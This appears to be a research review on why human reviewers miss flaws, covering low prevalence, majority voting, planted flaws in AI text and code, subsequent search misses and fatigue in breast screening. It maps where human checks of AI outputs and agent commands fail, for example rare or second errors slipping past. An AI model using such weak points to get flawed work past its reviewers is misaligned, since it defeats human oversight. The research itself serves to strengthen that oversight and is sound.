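This low-prevalence effect arises without images or any mistake by the worker. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking each draft, so the number of missed flaws stays constant. The harm comes when the worker misjudges how often drafts are flawed. A worker who believes that 1% of drafts are flawed when the true share is 10% will check each one for 0.8 minutes and miss 85 flaws per 1,000 drafts, ten times as many as a worker who knows the true share.

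The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as a constant chance of finding the flaw and no more than one flaw per draft. The model also depends on workers treating the later consequences of a missed flaw as their own, but many reviewers never have to deal with what they missed. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When Lijo told this reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

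The evidence on people comes only from their accounts of their own habits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or little was at stake.

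### Rare targets outside visual search

Some experiments have found an effect of prevalence in tasks that involve little or no search, such as comparing two fingerprints to decide whether they match. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, trainees and novices missed 29% of targets when half the pairs were targets, and 13% when targets were more common. This comparison doesn't show what happens when targets are rare. *You shall not pass* tested rare targets in a study of people checking faces against IDs. Participants made more errors on the rarer kind of pair, whether 20% of the pairs were mismatches or 20% were matches.

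The experiment closest to reading used email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave each participant 300 email interactions and varied the share that were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of their frequency. According to Kaspersky, a security company, the participants were 33 students and the threat was malware in an attachment.

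This is the best available sign that the effect extends beyond images. The task still differs considerably from reviewing AI outputs, because people can suspect an attachment from a stranger without reading an argument or looking up a fact. The sample is also small, and each participant in the 1% group saw only three attacks.

### Labelling cells for AI training

Epping and colleagues' study of blood-cell labelling comes from AI development. Each image showed a single cell, so participants didn't have to search a crowded display, but the results are still about pictures, not AI outputs.

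The first of their two studies reanalysed experiments with undergraduates. The students knew how common cancerous cells were and received no feedback in the main part of the experiments. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them.

Companies that sell labels usually collect several judgments of each image and combine them. Epping and colleagues imitated this by randomly drawing seven judgments per image and taking the majority answer. Voting reduced errors in nearly every condition, but at 10% prevalence it raised the miss rate, and larger crowds missed more than smaller ones.

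The reason is arithmetical. Let p now stand for the chance that one person recognises a cancerous cell. A majority of three recognises it if all three people do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The group therefore succeeds with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p from this leaves p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. So if each person is more likely to miss a flaw than to catch it, a majority vote misses it even more often. With a miss rate of 51.1%, p is 0.489. A group of three would catch 48.4% of the cancerous cells and a group of seven 47.6%, only slightly less than one person's 48.9%. If p were 0.3, however, a group of seven would catch 13%.

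The formula assumes that people err independently and that all cells are equally hard. In practice, some cells are so hard that almost everyone misses them. If people catch 90% of one half of the cells and 10% of the other half, a majority of seven will catch nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so the overall hit rate stays at 50%. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct a criterion that everybody shares. This doesn't depend on the items being pictures, so it applies equally to a panel that votes on AI answers. The problem is requiring a majority. If one flag were enough, three independent people with a p of 0.489 would catch 87% of the cells, although they would also raise more false alarms.

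### The field experiment

For the second study, Epping and colleagues recruited 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where labellers compete for small prizes. Two thirds of the images were new ones to label, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The rest were the known-answer images, on which the labellers also got feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images in some contests and 50% in others. The researchers also had some people answer yes or no and others use a slider to estimate the probability of cancer.

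With 20% of feedback images cancerous, the error rates on the new images were as follows. The group results combine nine judgments per image.

| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes/no answers or probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, recalibrated probabilities | about 58% | about 3% |
| Group, yes/no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Group, average of recalibrated probabilities | about 55% | under 3% |
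| Group, average recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

When half the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, even though the new images were the same. Epping and colleagues credit the feedback, but the change also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. In the yes/no contests, it changed what was rewarded too, because the ranking depended on accuracy on the feedback images. A strict criterion for calling a cell cancerous improves accuracy when only 20% of those images are cancerous, but not when half are.

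Recalibration corrects probability estimates after the fact. It uses the feedback images to find how a person's estimates differ from the truth, and then changes each estimate q into a new one, q*, with the formula

ln[q* / (1 − q*)] = a × ln[q / (1 − q)] + b

The number b moves all estimates up or down, and a makes them more or less extreme. For instance, if a is 1 and b is 1.5, an estimate of 30% becomes 66%.

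Recalibrating each person separately made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues point out that the correction is unstable because each person sees few images with feedback. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 cancerous ones with feedback. But signal detection theory predicts much of the increase even for a perfect correction. Individuals with a miss rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 12% have a d' of about 1.5. If they say "cancer" only when the true probability is above one half, they are treating misses and false alarms as equally bad. At 20% prevalence, the ideal criterion is then ln(4)/1.5, or 0.9, which gives a predicted miss rate of 57%, close to the 58% the researchers found.

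The group had better information than any of its members. When the average recalibrated estimate was between 29% and 43%, about three quarters of the cells were cancerous. A 50% cutoff counted these cells as healthy, which wasted that information. The second recalibration recovered it by moving many of the estimates above the cutoff. The final miss and false alarm rates correspond to a d' of about 3.2. At that sensitivity, even a criterion suited to rare targets leaves few misses.

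The errors also passed into AI systems. Epping and colleagues trained an image classifier on the group's yes/no labels, and it missed 24% of cancerous cells, almost as many as the labels did.

### Tests with planted flaws in AI text and code

In a growing number of experiments, people check real or simulated AI outputs in which researchers have planted flaws. In the study of answer length by Friedman and colleagues, participants rejected between 25% and 54% of flawed answers, even though they needed no outside knowledge to detect the flaws. Some participants noticed that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, and one wrote of "a switch at the end", but many accepted the conclusion anyway.

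The study is too small to support much more than that. Its 24 participants each judged seven flawed answers, giving 168 judgments divided among three lengths. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences in skill between participants, so even the wide intervals may be too narrow. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the effects of length, reading time and fatigue cannot be separated. The study does show that people can miss many flaws in short AI texts even when flaws are not rare, since almost half the texts were flawed.

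Physicians did no better when reviewing draft replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors and harmful omissions in the drafts, and physicians missed two thirds of the flawed ones on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Dissanayake and colleagues give the most detailed account of how reviewers miss flaws in code. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sound in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden flaw in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden flaws for which the researchers had a result. They fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second,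 after seeing how their earlier solutions had done.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the flawed code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 43 cases where a hidden flaw survived:

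| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the flaw but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases (79%), the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the flaw. These cases resemble the search errors of radiologists whose eyes never land on the nodule, except that the participants had often looked at the faulty code. The pattern fits the idea that code reviewers miss flaws mainly because they don't make the right check. If reviewers check less when flaws are rare, that would increase what is already the most common kind of miss.

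Participants had little sense of having missed anything, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of the difference must be time spent repairing the flaw.

One result looks like an effect of recent experience. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a sound task came in between. A single sound task may have been enough to make them relax. However, the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with hit rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden flaws after a visible failure and 39% before one, which is evidence against a strong effect.

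When hit rates are this low, majority voting also makes them lower. If three independent reviewers each catch 39% of flaws, at least two of them will catch the same flaw only 34% of the time.

Results are not always this poor. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those notes, and a clinician who remembers the conversation can check the note against it, while a reader of an AI answer may have nothing to check it against.

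### What the planted-flaw tests cannot show

Like the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, the programming study contained far more flaws than a reviewer would normally see. Half of the code that passed the automatic checks was flawed. Papers in other fields urge caution about this difference. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a test set with many cancers may make radiologists more vigilant, so its correction rates don't apply to routine screening. *You shall not pass* predicts that even its 20% condition understates the errors people make when under 1% of IDs are fake.

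A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For medium-length answers, participants in Friedman and colleagues' study had a d' of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.4, which gives the hit rate of 54%. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, the criterion rose by about 0.8 when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Nobody has shown that the same rise would occur with text, but if it did, the hit rate would drop to Φ(0.5 − 1.2), or 24%.

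Anthropic's test of permission prompts, with one dangerous command per session, came closer to working conditions. Testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But the test had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands more often, so testers may have missed them because they were rare, because they were hard to understand, or because a paid test didn't interest them.

### Experiments that come close

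Wolfe's laboratory at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has varied prevalence in tasks with a simulated AI. According to MedPath's *Project 3 Example*, a copy of the registration for one of these experiments, observers judge whether an array of coloured shapes is "bad" from its main colour. In one condition, the AI alerts them when its answer differs from theirs. In two earlier experiments, observers did better with these alerts than alone when half the arrays were bad, but significantly worse when 10% were. The newer experiment tests 12 observers at four prevalence levels from 10% to 90%. PlainTrial's *Project 3 Example* lists it as completed, but no results seem to have appeared. Any results would also come from a task that involves no reading, in which observers judge the arrays rather than something the AI has written.

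In another experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants with a better AI, a worse AI, or none. According to a summary by Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with the better AI became careless and made worse decisions than the others. This fits the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors. However, the recruiters were using an AI's advice to make their own assessments, not looking for flaws in a finished text.

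The time required may be one reason why nobody has published the direct test. To observe 100 encounters with a flaw at 1% prevalence, researchers need 10,000 reviews. At 5.8 minutes each, the average for missed flaws in the programming study, those reviews would take almost 1,000 hours. With short answers that took a minute each to review, the total would be 167 hours, or about four hours from each of 40 people.

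## Why finding one error makes the next easier to miss

Friedman et al. and Dissanayake et al. planted a single flaw in each bad answer or program. Real AI outputs often contain several, and a reviewer who finds one may become more likely to miss another. Radiologists have worried about this for decades. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes a seven-year-old with a painful elbow after a fall. The radiologist found two subtle fractures on the X-rays but missed a dislocation in the same joint.

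A subsequent search miss occurs when someone fails to find a target because they have already found another in the same item. W. J. Tuddenham and M. J. Smith described the problem in the 1960s. They thought radiologists stopped looking because the first finding satisfied them, so the profession called it "satisfaction of search". Psychologists later switched to "subsequent search miss" because that name doesn't assume a cause. Such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

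### Chest films and bone films

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of the idea, reported in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took chest films that showed an abnormality and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers scored only the responses to the original abnormality, which was identical in the two.

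The researchers plotted each radiologist's hit rate against the false alarm rate and measured the area under the curve, which reflects how well radiologists could distinguish abnormal from normal findings, not how readily they reported an abnormality. The area was smaller when the nodule was present. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers averaged the radiologists' separate curves (p = 0.025), but not when they pooled all the readings (p = 0.08).

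Berbaum's group repeated the experiment with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), in which 20 radiologists read 64 chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, radiologists in the older film studies mostly made fewer hits with no change in false alarms, while those in the newer digital studies tended to make fewer of both. The reason for the change is unknown, but the newer pattern suggests that radiologists become stricter about reporting anything else once they have found the nodule.

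In a study of bone X-rays by Ashman, Yu and Wolfman (2000), as summarised by Taylor, radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third findings. These figures alone don't show that detecting one finding made radiologists miss others, because the later findings may have been harder to see. If a radiologist would report a broken bone 78% of the time and a hairline crack 40% of the time, the same gap would appear even if neither finding affected detection of the other.

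A gap can appear even when all the findings are equally hard. Suppose that every film has two findings, that a radiologist has a 53% chance of reporting each, and that reporting one has no effect on the other. The radiologist misses both findings on 22% of films (0.47 × 0.47), so reports at least one on 78%, and reports both on 28% (0.53 × 0.53). Of the films with at least one reported finding, 36% (28/78) therefore have a second. If "first" means whichever finding the radiologist reported first, chance alone produces figures close to the published ones.

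### Choosing the baseline

To measure subsequent search misses, researchers need to compare how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find the same target after finding another one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that even this comparison can be misleading.

Suppose people find a faint target 65% of the time when it appears alone. They then search 100 displays that also contain an obvious target, which they always find and which doesn't affect their search for the faint one. They will still find the faint target in 65 displays, but in some of these, say 13, they will find it first. The usual method excludes those 13 displays because people didn't find the faint target second, which leaves 52 finds in 87 displays, or 60%. The apparent drop of five percentage points comes entirely from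 excluding displays in which the faint target was easy to find.

To correct for this, let a be the chance of finding the faint target when it is alone. Let s be the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first, which is 52/65, or 80%, in the example. If the first find does no harm, the expected hit rate for the faint target after the obvious one is

a × s / (a × s + 1 − a)

The effect is real only if the hit rate falls below this figure. The bias disappears if people always find the obvious target first, and it grows as the order varies more or the faint target becomes harder to find.

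Becker and colleagues applied the correction to three datasets. In two of their own experiments, with 59 students searching for letters, effects that had looked statistically significant disappeared. In another laboratory's data, the effect survived at about half its original size. They also cite a 1994 study of missed fractures in which the effect was significant only after the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which the radiologist had reported the distracting abnormality.

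A poor baseline can also hide an effect. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, showed two groups of students the same displays, each with one or two targets. The instructions to one group wrongly implied that some displays had none. That group quit sooner and found fewer of the single targets, but when there were two targets, it found both about as often as the other group did. Subtracting one hit rate from the other would make the first find seem less harmful in that group, but only because the group missed more single targets.

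The choice of baseline matters a great deal in a study of simulated breast images. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students. The images came in sets of three that differed only in their lesions. One image showed two lesions, and the other two images each showed a different one of that pair. Participants found 52.2% of lesions shown alone, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another.

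Chance could explain much of this 23-point drop. If both lesions have a 52.2% chance of detection and either is equally likely to come first, the formula gives an expected hit rate of 35% for the second lesion, even if finding one doesn't make the other harder to find. Matching the images removes some of this bias because it accounts for lesions in difficult places. But Becker and colleagues found that in an earlier experiment, matching reduced the measured effect by only 8%, while their own correction roughly halved it. The real effect in the mammogram study could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 23 points.

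The most convincing evidence comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Iowa study in which sixty people without medical training looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture contained up to two faces, some obvious and others faint. People found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those that appeared with an obvious face. This comparison avoids the selection bias because it includes every picture, whichever face people found first. In the pictures where people found the obvious face first, they found 46.2% of the faint faces, compared with a corrected expectation of 55.4%.

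Eighteen radiologists also took the test. They found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared alongside an obvious one. The group is too small to show that radiologists are more susceptible than other people, but their training evidently did not protect them in this task.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation, satisfaction, is that people stop searching too early after finding a target. It predicts that they spend less time looking for a second target than they would have spent on a first, and that those who stop soonest miss the most. A second explanation, perceptual set, is that people start looking for more of what they have just found. If so, they should be good at finding similar targets and bad at finding different ones. A third explanation, resource depletion, is that the first target continues to occupy attention and memory. People should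 then miss other targets even when they look straight at them, and do better once the first target is gone.

The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues found only mixed support for satisfaction. In a 1991 study, radiologists spent as long on chest films with two abnormalities as on films with one. But total time includes examining and reporting the first abnormality, so it can hide a shorter search for the second. A later study found such a shorter search with chest CT scans, which show the body in slices. When researchers added a nodule, radiologists spent 9 seconds more on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

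After subtracting reporting time, Hollingworth and colleagues found that people who missed a faint face had searched for 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious face. People who generally searched longer after finding one face found more of the faint faces in pictures with two faces (r = 0.54). They also showed a smaller subsequent-miss effect, but this correlation was weaker (r = −0.32), so search time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that effect between people. These correlations cannot prove that stopping early causes the misses, since careful people may both search longer and look more closely.

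Stopping early may also have been reasonable. Of the 60 pictures, 36 had an obvious face, and 12 of these also had a faint one, so after someone found an obvious face, the chance that another remained was one in three. Of the 24 pictures without an obvious face, half had a faint one. Anyone who noticed this pattern would have searched longer when they had not yet found a face.

An earlier experiment with the same task supports this interpretation. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2023), one group saw fewer pictures with two faces than another group did, and missed more of the second faces. The researchers reported this only in a conference abstract, without figures. Some subsequent search misses may thus be a form of the low-prevalence effect, in which people stop searching sooner because they expect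 no further targets.

Some evidence supports perceptual set, but it can't be the whole explanation. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, but still missed some that were identical to it. In the mammogram study by Adamo and colleagues, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first and 18.9% of those of a different kind. Experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, so similarity made no difference to them. They probably knew that the two kinds of lesion can occur together.

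The evidence for resource depletion is harder to interpret. Eye tracking shows that people often look at the second target without recognising it. In one study of chest films, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, whereas people searching simple displays of letters look at about half of the targets they miss. Removing the first target from the display as soon as someone finds it also reduces misses of the second. In another experiment, the search ended when participants found one target, and the same display reappeared a little later without that target. They then found the other target as often as if it had been the only one from the start.

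Removing the first target frees memory, but it also removes a reminder of what to look for, and showing the display again gives people a new search. Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, tested memory more directly by asking people to remember colours or shapes while they searched. In three experiments, the extra load did not affect how often they found the second target, which is hard to explain if a shortage of working memory causes the misses.

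In their review, Adamo and colleagues tried to combine the three explanations by proposing that the first target becomes a template in memory, which draws attention to similar objects and uses up capacity until it fades. Their mammogram study gave this only partial support, since experienced readers were no worse at finding lesions of a different kind. The theory also gives early stopping little importance, which the Iowa results now call into question. Several causes probably contribute, and early stopping probably matters most when targets are hard to see and people have reason to hurry.

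### Evidence from text and code

Researchers also found subsequent search misses in proofreading when they tracked the eyes of people looking for typos in paragraphs and lists of words. The effect is therefore not limited to pictures, but typos are visible on the page, unlike many flaws in AI outputs.

The closest experiment in code review concerns perceptual set. In *Primers or reminders? The effects of existing review comments on code review*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a change to a program. Some could see an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. If the bug was of a kind that developers don't normally consider, those who saw the comment were more likely to find another bug of the same kind. They were no less likely to find bugs of other kinds. However, the developers had not found the first bug themselves, so they had less reason to feel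 that their work was done.

*First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a code change with two planted bugs. The position of the file containing one of the bugs affected how likely they were to find it. The experiment was designed to study position, so it doesn't show whether finding one bug made the other harder to find. But position also makes that question hard to test in text or code, because people usually read from top to bottom. The second error they encounter is therefore also further down, where they may be paying less attention. A fair test would have to keep the subtle error in the same place and vary only whether an obvious one comes before it.

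No published experiment appears to have tested whether finding one error makes the next easier to miss in AI outputs, or in manuscripts under peer review. Records of real code reviews can't settle the question either. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), files near the top of a change receive more comments, yet over 57% of these files later needed a bug fix. Perhaps reviewers relaxed after making a comment, but the files may also have been more complicated, or the comments may have been about style.

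### An AI output with two errors

Suppose an AI system's summary of a contract names the wrong company in the first line, which any reviewer would notice. Further down, it gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 60, which a reviewer will notice only by checking the contract.

Each of the three explanations suggests a way a reviewer could miss the second error. The reviewer may feel that finding one error is enough and read the rest without checking it. They may start checking every name but no numbers. Or they may still be thinking about how the wrong company got into the summary when they reach the notice period. A reviewer who wrongly "corrects" a sound sentence may relax as much as one who finds a real error. Radiologists may do the same when they report a harmless spot and miss a cancer.

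Subsequent search misses cause harm when the reviewer fixes the errors they found and accepts the rest of the output, which is common with documents and code. The misses don't matter if the reviewer rejects the whole output. For example, a reviewer who refuses an agent's command because of one dangerous step also prevents the harm from any others they missed.

To compare the options, we consider 100 summaries that each contain both the wrong company and the wrong notice period. We assume that reviewers always catch the wrong company, which is the obvious error. We also assume that they catch the wrong notice period 80% of the time when it is the only error, and 60% of the time after they have found the wrong company. Nobody has measured these rates for AI outputs, but the drop of 20 percentage points is close to what Hollingworth and colleagues found for radiologists looking for faces.

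Reviewers who correct the company name, finish reading and then accept the summary let through 40 of the 100 wrong notice periods. They would have let through 20 without the obvious error in the name. Reviewers who stop reading once they have corrected the name will let through nearly all 100.

Reviewers could instead ask the AI system for a new summary. If all 100 new summaries have a wrong notice period but the right company, reviewers will miss 20 of the errors. If only 30 have a wrong notice period, they will miss six. But the system may misread the contract in the same way again. If every new summary repeats both errors, reviewers will again miss 40 wrong notice periods. A new summary can also contain errors that the old one did not, so reviewers have to check all of it.

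The last option is to correct every error found in the first reading and then review the summary again from the start. The first reading leaves 40 wrong notice periods. If the second catches 80% of them, eight remain, but this is optimistic because it assumes the missed errors are no harder to find than the others. At the other extreme, the reviewer may have missed 20 of the 40 only because they had already found another error, and would always miss the other 20. A second reading by the same reviewer would then leave 20 errors. A different reviewer may do better, since the original one could make the same mistake twice.

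| What reviewers do after finding the obvious error | Subtle errors missed, per 100 summaries |
|---|---|
| Correct it, finish reading and accept | 40 |
| Regenerate, and both errors always return | 40 |
| Regenerate, and only the subtle error always returns | 20 |
| Regenerate, and only the subtle error returns, in 30 summaries | 6 |
| Correct it, finish reading and review afresh | 8 to 20 |

Regenerating and reviewing afresh both require a second reading, which takes time that reviewers could spend on other summaries. The second reading is more worthwhile the more often errors occur together. An obvious face in the forest pictures made it less likely that a faint one remained, but an obvious error in an AI output may mean that the system misunderstood the source, which would make further errors more likely.

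Suppose that 5% of all summaries give the wrong notice period, but 30% of those that name the wrong company do. If 40% of the wrong notice periods remain after one reading, then 12 in every 100 summaries with a corrected company name still have one. A second reading would catch between half and four fifths of these, or 6 to 10 per 100 summaries. A first reading of 100 ordinary summaries would catch at most four. On these assumptions, reviewers who want to catch subtle errors should reread a summary in which they have just found an obvious one before moving on.

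## Do reviewers miss more as a session goes on?

Many safety rules are based on the assumption that people miss more the longer they keep looking. Under a European regulation, airport screeners must take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit does not come from research on baggage screening. An airport security expert told them it was probably based on older laboratory studies of attention.

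People use "fatigue" for at least three things. A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over time on a monitoring task, and it can appear within half an hour in someone who is well rested. Tiredness from a long day or a lost night's sleep can affect review from the first item of a session. In criterion drift, the reviewer gradually needs more evidence before flagging an item, so hits and false alarms both fall. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) criticize many vigilance studies for relying on hit rates and reaction times, which can't separate criterion drift from a decline in the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

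### The clock experiments

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. He built a simplified version of the task, in which a pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps around a blank background and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate fell sharply during the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth's group recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

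There are two traditional explanations for the decline in detection. According to overload theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, while underload theory holds that the work is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Detection should therefore fall more steeply when items arrive quickly if overload is the cause, and when little happens if underload is. Laboratory experiments favour overload on this point, because detection falls more steeply at a faster pace.

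A newer explanation, which Rubinstein proposed in 2020, is that people change how they work to save effort. They speed up and report fewer targets, so hits, false alarms and response times all fall. Depleted resources alone would not explain the faster responses.

Some of the decline in detection over a laboratory session may occur because people come to need stronger evidence before they report a signal. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which people became stricter in this way, less able to detect the signal, and more prone to lapses of attention. Later studies using the same method confirmed the increased strictness and the lapses, but not the reduced ability to detect the signal.

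The decline tends to be largest when items arrive quickly, the signal is faint, and observers must compare each item with a standard from memory. Signals that soon disappear and a pace set by someone other than the observer can also contribute to a decline.

Radiologists have shown similar declines in tests. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which clinicians read sets of images with many abnormalities. The table shows the change over one session in percentage points, and an asterisk marks each statistically significant change.

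| Images read in one session | Change in hit rate | Change in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | −8* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | −3 |

The very large fall in the last row came from the study in which radiologists had the least control over pace, because the CT images scrolled past at a fixed speed. The radiologists gave the lowest possible rating to 10% of the abnormal scans among the first 25 cases and to 41% among the last 25.

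None of the six studies was designed to measure change over a session. Most used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have come late by chance. The researchers also ran many tests without correcting for the chance of a false result. Still, the results from the longer sessions are consistent with *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (2024), a training study in which readers' accuracy tended to worsen after 50 scans in a batch.

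### A million mammograms

Two readers check every mammogram in the English breast screening programme. If readers become less vigilant towards the end of a batch, two who read in the same order will both be least vigilant on the same mammograms. Reversing the order for one of them should prevent this, because each would then start with the mammograms the other reads last.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a randomised trial at 46 screening centres. For each batch, software randomly assigned the second reader to review the cases in the same order as the first reader or in reverse. The analysis covered 1,194,147 women.

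| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the two readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 16 centres that concealed the first reader's decision from the second reader also found no difference. At the other 30 centres the second reader could see that decision, which might have hidden an effect. A better objection is that the batches were short. Half contained 35 women or fewer, and a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read.

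But many readers read several batches without a break, and the software recorded the time of every decision. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used these records to follow 360 experts through sessions of up to 200 consecutive cases. They counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break. The data covered 1,069,566 women, including 8,761 whose cancers screening found and 2,046 who developed symptoms of cancer within the next three years.

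The experts found cancers at about the same rate throughout, but recalled fewer women and worked faster:

| Position since last break | Women recalled | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

At the median reading time of 36 seconds, 200 cases take two hours, as long as Mackworth's experiment. The pattern was the same for definitions of a break ranging from 10 minutes to eight hours.

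The researchers also checked whether the women or the readers differed between early and late positions in a session. Recall rates and reading times fell in the same way when readers went through the cases in reverse order, so easier cases at the end can't explain the change. Both also fell within sessions of any given length, so the change wasn't only due to quick, strict readers working longer.

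Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers lower their quitting threshold and raise their criterion, much as searchers do when targets are rare. They see no sign that d' changes. They think detection held up because English readers are initially very willing to recall women, so a slightly stricter criterion mostly excludes women with minimal signs of cancer.

### The case against fixed limits

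On this evidence, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that breast screening programmes should not limit how long expert readers work without a break. A limit would not help readers find more cancers, and each break would partly reverse the fall in false alarms that occurs as a session goes on. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of sessions that followed at least eight hours away from the screen, and 4.7% when sessions that followed 20-minute breaks were included. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the first and the 200th case amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. The researchers recommend letting readers choose their own breaks, protecting them from interruptions, and allowing up to 200 cases in a row.

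They describe the change over a session as an improvement in accuracy, but with about 99% of the women healthy, accuracy can rise even as readers miss more cancers. The argument therefore depends on how firmly the data rule out a fall in cancer detection.

The results don't rule out a modest decline in detection. For every five further cases, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8% (95% interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise). The estimate depends heavily on cases early in a batch, because half the batches had 35 cases or fewer and readers typically completed about two batches a day.

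Readers could also stop when they felt tired, so those who reached the 200th case probably still felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of equal length does not remove this selection effect. The study therefore supports letting experts decide when to stop, but it can't show what would happen if a manager required 200 cases without a break.

### The Norwegian data

A similar study in Norway did find a fall in detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. The first four columns below show their estimates, adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. The last two are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

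| Position in batch | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
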